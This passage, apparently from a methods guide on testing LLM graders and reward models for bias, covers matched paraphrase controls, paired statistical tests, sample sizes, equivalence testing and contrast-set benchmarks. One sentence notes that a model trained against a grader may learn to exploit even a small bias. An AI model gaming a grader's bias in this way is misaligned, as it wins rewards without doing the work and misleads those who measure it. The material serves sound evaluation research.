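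The strictest control is a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens as the edit under test, because larger rewordings flip more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A mismatched control would therefore understate or exaggerate the edit's effect. For example, a one-word gender swap would look harmless compared with a full rewrite.

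To match the sizes of the edits, GPT-5.2 paraphrased each text in up to 50 attempts and was told after each one how many tokens it had changed. The paraphrase had to change the same share of tokens as the attribute edit, within half a percentage point. If every attempt missed, the closest one below the target was normally kept. In one case a gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache". Matching worked for 98% of the gender edits. It usually failed for edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, where only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough and the rest changed too little.

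### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues applied these controls to MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes in gender and style affected LLMs more than they affected human experts. The model answers three yes/no questions about each patient: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The four edits are swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") and adding colourful language ("really", exclamations).

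With two Llama models and five measures of change, this makes 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. Only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests, all from colourful language on the smaller model. That edit flipped the model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. The figure may be slightly too high, since some of the paraphrases for this edit made too small a change. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

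The weaker controls would have given a different picture. Against the irrelevant sentence, the same colourful edit had an excess of 26 points instead of 17, and uncertain language had significant effects too. Regrading was also easier to beat. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, answers changed more than repeated sampling could explain, but 12 of those 14 did not beat the paraphrases on any measure. (The two tests use different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the difference comes from the control itself.)

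A test that rejects nearly every apparent effect might be unable to detect real ones, so they also ran a positive control, an edit that should certainly change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender as before but asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, 84 and 96 percentage points more than under paraphrasing. For a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth barely crossed the usual threshold, which isn't surprising when testing five measures. The larger model showed little effect.

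The positive control is very easy. It shows that the method can detect an enormous effect, but with 100 patients the method could still miss a bias of two or three points. Someone testing a grader could use a harder positive control, such as a small arithmetic slip in an otherwise correct solution.

### Unsigned and signed measures

A flip rate, like CALM's robustness rate, is unsigned, meaning it ignores which way the verdicts changed. A signed measure, such as the average change in score, keeps the direction. The two can disagree completely. Suppose a grader scores 100 answers from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark, and a tester tries two edits. Edit A lowers ten scores by 2 points and raises ten others by 2, and all twenty cross the pass mark, so the flip rate is 20% and the average change is zero. Edit B lowers every score by 0.3 but moves none across the pass mark, so the flip rate is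 zero and the average change is -0.3.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass becomes fail | 10 | 0 |
| Fail becomes pass | 10 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 0% |
| Average change in score | 0 | −0.3 |

Edit A makes the grader look badly biased, although the grade changes cancel out. Edit B shows directional bias, which would not show up in a report of pass rates.

Some unsigned measures are more sensitive than the flip rate because they use the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities before an edit (P) with those after it (Q) through their average, M:

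JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the probability of "pass" falls from 95% to 85%, the verdict stays the same but the JSD is about 0.02. A rise from 85% to 95% gives the same JSD, so JSD can detect the shift in edit B but not its direction.

To measure direction, Yang and colleagues used biographies of professors and nurses. Two Qwen3 models chose the person's profession, and the outcome was the log-odds of "professor", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". For each biography i, they subtracted the log-odds after a paraphrase from the log-odds after a gender swap. They then fitted this difference, Δᵢ, with a regression:

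Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

Here dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. With equally many swaps each way, as in this dataset, the estimate of β is the average Δ for swaps to female minus the average Δ for swaps to male, divided by two. If those averages were −0.3 and +0.7, the estimate would be −0.5. The +0.2 shift common to both kinds of swap would be treated as a general effect of editing and would not change the estimate.

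On 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.5 for both models, so changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit. If the two professions were equally likely, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the odds were rarely close to even. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer, and gender swaps flipped answers less than 1 percentage point more often than paraphrases did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, this excess was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model, but β still was.

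This result also limits what we can conclude from the negative findings. None of the 120 MedPerturb tests measured whether answers moved towards yes or no, and neither did the tests on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 yes/no decisions about people of different age, race and gender. On DiscrimEval, describing a person as Black instead of white raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons showed a larger effect than the paraphrases. If paraphrases move the log-odds just as far but in random directions, an unsigned test will find no difference even when the demographic edit always moves them in the same direction. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because these comparisons all start from one reference person and don't run in both directions. A tester could still compare the average signed shift under each edit with the average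 signed shift under its paraphrase.

That comparison is necessary because a harmless edit can have a direction too. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four graders read 3,822 responses about pairs of people and decide whether each response pointed to one of the two or to neither. They then put typos in about 30% of the words. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict from "neither" to a particular person 240 times and went the other way only twice. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24. A tester who saw only the 240 changes might blame whatever attribute the messy text happened to have. (No one checked by hand that every response kept its meaning, and a typo in a name could matter here.)

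### Using the design on graders

The tester has the grader score the original answer, a version with the attribute changed, and a paraphrase with the same share of changed tokens, then rescore the original to measure noise. The attribute's effect is the average score change under the attribute edit minus the average change under the paraphrase. If the attribute is a label outside the answer, such as the author's name, the control should be a reworded label. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for graders, already paraphrases the graded answer and checks whether the score stays the same. *Counter-GAP* (2023) used baseline subtraction earlier to measure gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It subtracted the models' inconsistency within one gender from their inconsistency across genders.

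Weng and colleagues tested graders that judge whether an AI agent's actions complied with a safety policy. They reworded the policy, kept the record of actions the same, and counted changed verdicts. As a baseline, they also regraded unchanged prompts. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on regrading and about 7.9% after the rewording, a difference of 1.1 points that is not significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.7% on regrading and about 4.3% after the rewording, a significant difference of 3.6 points. Without the baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would seem more affected by the rewording than Claude Haiku 4.5.

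Subtraction can mislead when graders are noisy, however. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reworded the instructions given to 25 graders and subtracted each grader's agreement with itself from its agreement across the two wordings. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when graders rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. But noisy graders seemed less sensitive to wording. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent) instead of by direct calls, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4.

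Suppose a grader passes an answer 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Two runs with the same wording agree 52% of the time, and two runs with different wordings agree 48% of the time. Those agreement rates differ by only 4 points, although the chance of passing has moved by 20. In general, this gap in agreement is half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, so moderate shifts barely change it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from graders that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. The signed difference in average pass rates would recover the full 20 points, given enough runs.

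### Is the paraphrase baseline too strict?

A paraphrase meant to preserve the meaning may still change it. In a medical text, a small change in wording can make a symptom sound worse or a patient less reliable, and the model should then change its answer. The baseline would include these justified changes, which might make it large enough to hide a real effect of the attribute.

Yang and colleagues accept this, but reply that the error makes the test conservative. They argue that an effect that exceeds an inflated baseline is more credible, while one that doesn't may still exist but can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording. They also don't insist on paraphrases, only on comparing an edit with some harmless alternative. This is a fair defence of their positive results, but it is less useful for certifying that a grader is unbiased, because a sloppy paraphraser makes it easier for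 a biased grader to pass.

The objection is stronger for graders than for models answering medical questions, because rewording can make an answer clearer and a grader may be right to reward that. People can check the paraphrases before they are used. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each reworded policy with the original on six points, such as its exceptions and how much risk it allowed, and kept only those that all three considered equivalent. On the first attempt, 97% passed. Doing this for graded answers would take more work, since every answer needs its own paraphrase. Rewriting both versions of an answer, as RATE does, controls for improvements that the rewriting model makes every time.

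A signed comparison also reduces the problem. If some paraphrases improve an answer and others harm it, both kinds raise the baseline's flip rate and JSD, but their effects largely cancel in the average score change.

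## Paired tests for a consistent direction

The average change in score is rarely exactly zero, even for an unbiased grader, because noise affects each grade in a pair independently. To find out whether a grader is biased in one direction, the tester has to compare the average change with what noise alone would produce.

### Why pairing reduces variance

For each pair i, the tester subtracts one grade from the other, always in the same order:

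dᵢ = (grade with the attribute) − (grade without it)

If the edits changed nothing else, the average of these differences estimates the attribute's effect. (Where a paraphrase serves as a baseline, the tester subtracts its score change from dᵢ first, and the same tests apply.)

One could instead grade one set of answers with the attribute and a different set without it. But some answers are much better than others, and that variation would end up in the comparison. Within a pair, a weak answer is weak in both versions, so most of the variation cancels:

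Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A and B are the scores of the two versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same algebra applies to one grader scoring two versions of an answer. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.875. The variance of A − B is 4 + 4 = 8 without pairing and 8 − 2 × 0.875 × 4 = 1 with pairing, so 200 pairs give as precise an estimate of the mean difference as 1,600 separate answers in each group.

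Part of the remaining variance is the grader's run-to-run noise, which the tester can reduce by grading each version several times and averaging. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to 2 to 4. Averaging helps less when a grader nearly always repeats its verdict.

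Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. A grader that passes a borderline answer 60% of the time at temperature 1 may pass it every time at temperature 0, so a small random variation becomes a fixed one that regrading can't average out. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Tests for scores

With n pairs and a standard deviation s of the differences, the standard error of the mean difference is s/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. The paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error to get a t-statistic, then converts it into a p-value, the probability of a t-statistic at least this far from zero if the attribute had no average effect. For 200 pairs with a mean shift of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.071, the interval runs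 from 0.06 to 0.34, the t-statistic is 2.8, and p is about 0.005.

This suits continuous scores, such as the outputs of a reward model. The interval relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on that with fewer than a few hundred data points. For graded scores, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends the paired bootstrap. The tester draws n pairs at random with replacement, computes the mean difference, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. (This doesn't rescue a very small sample, which may simply not contain the rare large differences.)

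On a coarse scale, such as 1 to 5, many pairs show no difference in score, and a few large differences can dominate the mean. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test limits their influence. It drops the zero differences, ranks the rest by absolute size, and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. Suppose the nonzero differences are +3, +2, +1, +1 and −1. The three smallest share the average rank of 2, and the others get ranks 4 and 5. The ranks of the rises add up to 13, and the one fall has rank 2. The rank-biserial correlation, a common effect size for this test, is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73, on a scale from −1 to +1.

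*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used the test on 48 research proposals scored by both an older and a newer version of a Mistral model. The two versions gave 46% of the proposals identical scores, so the median change was zero. Among the rest, the newer version tended to score higher, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.74 and p = 0.0004. The correlation describes only the proposals whose scores changed, so the tester should also report the share of ties and the mean difference. If every change is a single point, all the ranks are equal and the test reduces to counting rises and falls.

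### Tests for verdicts

When a grader gives only pass/fail verdicts, a paired test can use only the counts of outcomes. Suppose a grader judges each of 200 answers twice, once with a note saying a professor wrote it and once with a note saying a student did.

| | Passes as student's | Fails as student's |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes as professor's** | 130 | 22 |
| **Fails as professor's** | 8 | 40 |

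The 170 pairs with matching verdicts carry no information about direction. The other 30 are discordant, with 22 favouring the professor and 8 favouring the student. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability that 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. Of the 2³⁰ possible sequences of tosses, 8,656,937 contain eight heads or fewer, a share of 0.0081. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits the other way gives p = 0.016. The sign test does the same calculation on the signs of score differences.

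The difference in pass rates measures the size of the bias, which the p-value does not. The pass rate is 76% with the professor's name and 69% with the student's, a net shift of (22 − 8)/200, or 7 percentage points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b and c are the two discordant counts (22 and 8) and n is the number of pairs (200). The standard error here is 2.7 points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 12.3 points.

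If the 30 discordant pairs had split 15 to 15, the flip rate would still be 15%, but the net shift would be zero and p would be 1.

The coin toss is the right comparison even for a noisy grader. If a grader passes a borderline answer 60% of the time under either label, it has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance of passing only the professor's copy and the same chance of passing only the student's. The test is therefore valid with one verdict per version and needs no separate estimate of the noise, as *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical agents, points out. The same paper warns that effects in opposite directions can cancel. A grader that favours professors on essays and students on proofs could also produce a split of 15 to 15, so it helps to check the split within each type of item.

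The test has little power when there are very few discordant pairs. Five pairs that all go in the same direction give p = 0.0625, so getting below 0.05 takes at least six. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a model with human listeners on eight or fewer clips at a time, and only two of its 48 comparisons were significant, both with a split of 8 to 0.

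Some versions of the test are less conservative. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p = 0.011 for our example, as does the usual chi-squared approximation. In Kotawala's simulations of 500 questions, these two had about 3 percentage points more power (the probability of detecting a real effect) than the exact test. The choice rarely matters, but one gap between two models on a benchmark of 10,042 questions had p = 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. Kotawala calculates that reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions.

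Counting flips in only one direction can also overstate a grader's directional bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) added misleading cues that favored the worse answer, for example by making it longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of its correct verdicts (10.2%) to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right, so the net shift was only 2.1% of all 4,504 comparisons. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net shift of 21.5%. Both shifts were significant, but they combine up to 12 kinds of cue, so they don't show which cues were responsible.

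Pairwise verdicts need the same care. The software package pairwiseLLM has graders compare writing samples in both orders. An archived experiment in its *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* tested whether the sample shown first won half of all verdicts, treating the two orders as independent. With one prompt, GPT-4o chose the first position in 41.8% of verdicts (p = 0.002) and the same winner in both orders for 83.7% of pairs. The 20 samples formed 190 pairs, so if no verdicts are missing, these percentages imply that the winner changed in 31 pairs and that GPT-4o chose the second position both times in all 31. The other 159 pairs gave each position one win, which pulled the overall rate towards 50%. An exact test on the 31 to 0 split gives a p-value of about one in a billion. The package now tests the inconsistent pairs.

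| Grades | Suitable test | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores | Paired t-test | Mean difference and interval |
| Coarse scale, many ties | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Mean difference, bootstrap interval, share of ties |
| Pass/fail or win/loss | Exact McNemar or sign test | Net shift and interval, flip rate |

### How many pairs to collect

The tester needs to choose the smallest shift worth detecting, δ. At the usual 5% level, the mean difference is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift is δ, the observed mean will exceed that threshold 80% of the time when δ lies a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. Solving for n gives

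n = (z for significance + z for power)² × σ²/δ²

With σ = 1 point and a shift of δ = 0.2 points, the required number of pairs is 2.8² × 1/0.04, or about 196. Halving the shift to 0.1 raises the number to 784.

Verdict differences can only be −1, 0 or +1, so their variance is the flip rate minus the square of the net shift. With a flip rate of 15%, detecting a net shift of 7 points takes about 232 pairs, slightly more than in the example above. Detecting a shift of 3 points takes about 1,300 pairs.

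Miller's version of the formula separates out the grader's noise, so the tester can decide between more pairs and more runs. In one example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Another example leads Miller to suggest at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. (It arrives at 969 from a variance of 1/9, but the stated inputs give 1/12, and hence about 727.)

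Some sample-size calculators were built for unpaired comparisons. Kotawala shows that multiplying the per-group output of two popular tools, G*Power and R's pwr, by one minus the correlation gives about half the correct number of pairs. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 pairs when 1,028 are needed.

All these calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of pairs in advance. A tester who wants to stop at the first significant result needs a test that stays valid however often the results are checked.

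### Pairs that share a prompt

The tests above treat every pair as independent. But five answers to the same prompt may all gain from a longer version because the prompt asks for detail, in which case they are closer to one observation than to five. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pairs per prompt, and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the differences are within a prompt. Suppose our 200 score pairs come from 40 prompts with five answers each, and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 200 pairs give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.071 to 0.105, and the shift of 0.2 points is no longer significant.

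When every prompt has the same number of pairs, a simple remedy is to average the differences within each prompt and run the t-test on the 40 averages. Bootstrapping whole prompts is more general and also works for verdicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

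Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, into its 14 subjects, with about 859 questions each. For one pair of neighbouring models, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but the number of questions needed to separate the models rose from 432 to 13,621.

Adding items doesn't reduce the error from the choice of grader and prompt, just as it doesn't reduce the grader offsets that Zhu and colleagues measured. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. On a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. An interval from one grader with one prompt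 therefore applies only to that combination.

The same goes for items. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. A bias test is usually meant to estimate the second, since the grader will score other answers too. Estimates of the second have wider intervals.

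### Testing many attributes

A tester who checks 12 harmless attributes at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the k smallest as findings. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related.

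Take the professor label's p-value of 0.016 and four invented ones:

| Attribute | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Author label | 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Tone | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Headings | 0.035 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Citations | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Only length is significant under Holm's method, while the first four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is looser, which makes sense for a first screening when a follow-up test will catch the mistakes. Holm's method is better for a public claim that a particular grader is biased.

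Correcting for multiple comparisons often changes the conclusions. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether various prompting methods made graders agree more often with people. Five of 20 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after Holm's correction. One of Zhang and Yang's 11 main results was an apparent increase in strictness between two Gemma models. Its p-value was about 0.045, and it was not significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On a larger and more typical set of proposals, the increase fell from 0.30 to 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero.

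### Showing that a bias is small

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. The 15-to-15 split has a p-value of 1, but its 95% interval runs from −5.4 to +5.4 points, so a bias of 4 points in either direction is quite possible. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). I would not call that grader unbiased, because the net shift was 1.5 points, with an interval from about 0 to 3, and its average score margin in favour of the better answer also shrank, from 9.15 to 8.54.

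To show that a bias is small, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) starts from a margin Δ, the largest bias that would be acceptable, and then tests two hypotheses:

- the bias is −Δ or lower
- the bias is +Δ or higher

If the tester can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the bias lies within the margin. Equivalently, the tester can check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side. For the 15-to-15 split, the 90% interval is ±4.5 points, so the grader passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. With the same flip rate and no true bias, the tester would need about 1,430 pairs for an 80% chance of passing at 3 points.

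Xu and colleagues used this procedure to check the quality of edited answers. The smallest p-value from ordinary t-tests on the same ratings was 0.086, which alone would not have shown that any difference was small.

The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the margin is 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. If the tester instead finds the smallest margin the data would have passed, the result is what Zhang and Yang call an exclusion bound. It rules out larger effects but doesn't show that effects within the bound are negligible. In one of their experiments, with 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and they treat that result as inconclusive.

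A bias can also be both statistically significant and within the margin. With 10,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 1 point, a shift of 0.05 points is five standard errors from zero but well within a margin of 0.2. A bias that small may be acceptable for a benchmark whose models differ by a full point. A grader used in training needs a tighter margin, since the model may learn to exploit even a small bias.

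## Contrast sets: pairs whose grades should differ

A grader that gives every answer a 7 would pass all the bias tests described so far, even though its grades are worthless. Its score stays the same when the author's name changes or the answer gets longer, so its average shift is zero. These tests measure invariance, which is whether a grade stays the same when it should. A tester also has to measure sensitivity, which is whether the grade changes when the quality of the answer does.

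Real graders can lack sensitivity. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a grader that compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. On two benchmarks of correct and incorrect answers, it was right 50.8% and 47.5% of the time, no better than chance. It could still do well on a test for position bias because it scores each answer separately. The same paper also reports an accuracy of 58.1% that came from giving every item the same verdict, which matched the label on 58.1% of the items.

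### The original contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to test sensitivity in language-understanding models. An expert takes an item, called the pivot, from an existing test and makes small edits that change the correct answer. In one pivot, a sentence correctly states that two similar chow dogs are face to face in a photo. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the sentence false.

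The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set of all inputs x′ close to x, each with its correct label y′:

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is how far an edit may go. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the pivot's label. In practice, Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge what counts as close. Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the pivot, so it is stricter than accuracy. If each set has one true and one false statement, a model that always answers "true" gets half the items right but has zero consistency.

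Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower than on the original tests. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. On the reading test DROP, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and consistency was only 39.0%. Human scores, measured on four of the tests, fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items were not much harder. The models had probably learned shortcuts that worked on the original tests.

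These models are long out of date, but passing a contrast set still proves much less than failing one. A failure proves that a model gets something wrong near the pivot, whereas a pass covers only a few of the possible edits.

### Four versions of one answer

For a grader, the input is a question with one or two answers, and the edit makes an answer better or worse. A tester can combine this edit with a bias test by changing quality and style separately. Suppose the question is how long it takes to drive 150 km at 60 km/h. The answer is 2.5 hours, which people sometimes misread as 2 hours 50 minutes.

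| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The drive takes 2 hours 30 minutes. | **Travel time:** The drive takes **2 hours 30 minutes**. Have a safe trip! |
| **Incorrect** | The drive takes 2 hours 50 minutes. | **Travel time:** The drive takes **2 hours 50 minutes**. Have a safe trip! |

If the standard is correctness alone, the grader should score the top row above the bottom row and treat the columns alike. Here are invented scores from four graders:

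| Grader | Correct, plain | Correct, polished | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, polished | Effect of correctness | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Style-led | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Lenient on polished errors | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The correctness effect is the average difference in grade between correct and incorrect answers written in the same style. The polish effect is the average difference in grade between polished and plain answers that are equally correct. The constant and accurate graders both have a polish effect of zero, so only the correctness effect distinguishes them.

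The last grader shows why the tester should polish wrong answers as well as right ones. It gives correct answers an 8 whether or not they are polished, so a test that used only correct answers would find no bias. But polishing a wrong answer raises its score by 4 points.

The most demanding test compares the plain correct answer with the polished incorrect one. The gap between their scores always equals the correctness effect minus the polish effect. For the style-led grader, that is 1 − 2 = −1, so the incorrect answer scores higher. Comparing the polished correct answer with the plain incorrect one adds the two effects, so the same grader favours the correct answer by 3 points and looks competent.

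### Benchmarks of correct and incorrect answers

Many older benchmarks for reward models took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. A grader could do well on them by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect answer to most prompts. For chat questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors into its own answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings.

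Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy" (the correct answer has the more elaborate style), three are "normal" (the styles match) and three are "hard" (the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style).

One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

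In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Li, Miao and colleagues ran newer graders on 500 RM-Bench prompts. JEV is a cheap commercial grader that returns a verdict and probabilities without any text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Grader | Tested in | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
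| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| JEV | 2026 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 |

Skywork had the highest average of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, yet it did worse than chance on hard pairs. BTRM and SOLAR have nearly equal average accuracy (64.9% and 64.8%) but opposite biases, as BTRM favours elaborate answers and SOLAR favours concise ones. GPT-6 Astra does about equally well whichever answer is more elaborate, but JEV still scores almost 13 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. This suggests that strong graders have largely overcome this style bias, but cheap ones may not have.

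Even the normal pairs aren't perfectly matched in length. In the chat section, detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, perhaps because explaining an invented fact takes extra words. A grader that favours longer answers would lose some accuracy there as well. In mathematics, the lengths are nearly identical.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on errors that are hard to find. Each of its 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-4o to the same difficult question. Unlike Gardner's small edits, the two answers can differ in many ways, but their style is similar because the same model wrote both. A grader sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it picks a different answer when the order changes, so guessing independently each time would score about 25%, and always choosing the first position would score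 zero.

Among the models Tan and colleagues tested as graders, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the best, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra tied for first on JudgeBench, and JEV trailed it by 12 points. When people reviewed 69 disputed items without knowing which grader had given which verdict, they agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. JEV fell behind mainly where a grader has to work out the answer itself, as in mathematics and logic puzzles. Such failures come from a lack of ability and needn't be biased in any direction.

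*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the other answer tends to look better. In the largest group of these, a weak model answered the actual instruction and a stronger source answered a similar but different one. GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Better prompts raised the adversarial figure to as much as 82.8%. These results are three years old, and current models may do much better.

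The method used to select a benchmark's hard items affects which graders do badly on it. Zeng and colleagues discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based graders mostly got right, so ChatGPT's worse-than-chance results on the adversarial pairs partly result from this selection. JudgeBench has a milder version of this problem, because it consists of questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a grader fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Gardner and colleagues wrote their items without using models, to avoid tailoring them to one model's weaknesses.

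### A quality ladder, and the threshold for a tie

The answers in a pair can also differ by less than correct and incorrect answers do. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, measured how small a difference in quality a grader can detect. For each of ten tasks, they wrote a five-step ladder of answers in which each step keeps the earlier required elements and adds one more, so an answer with three elements is better by construction than one with two. The answers within a task have similar lengths, so a grader can't find the better one just by picking the longer one. Each grader saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

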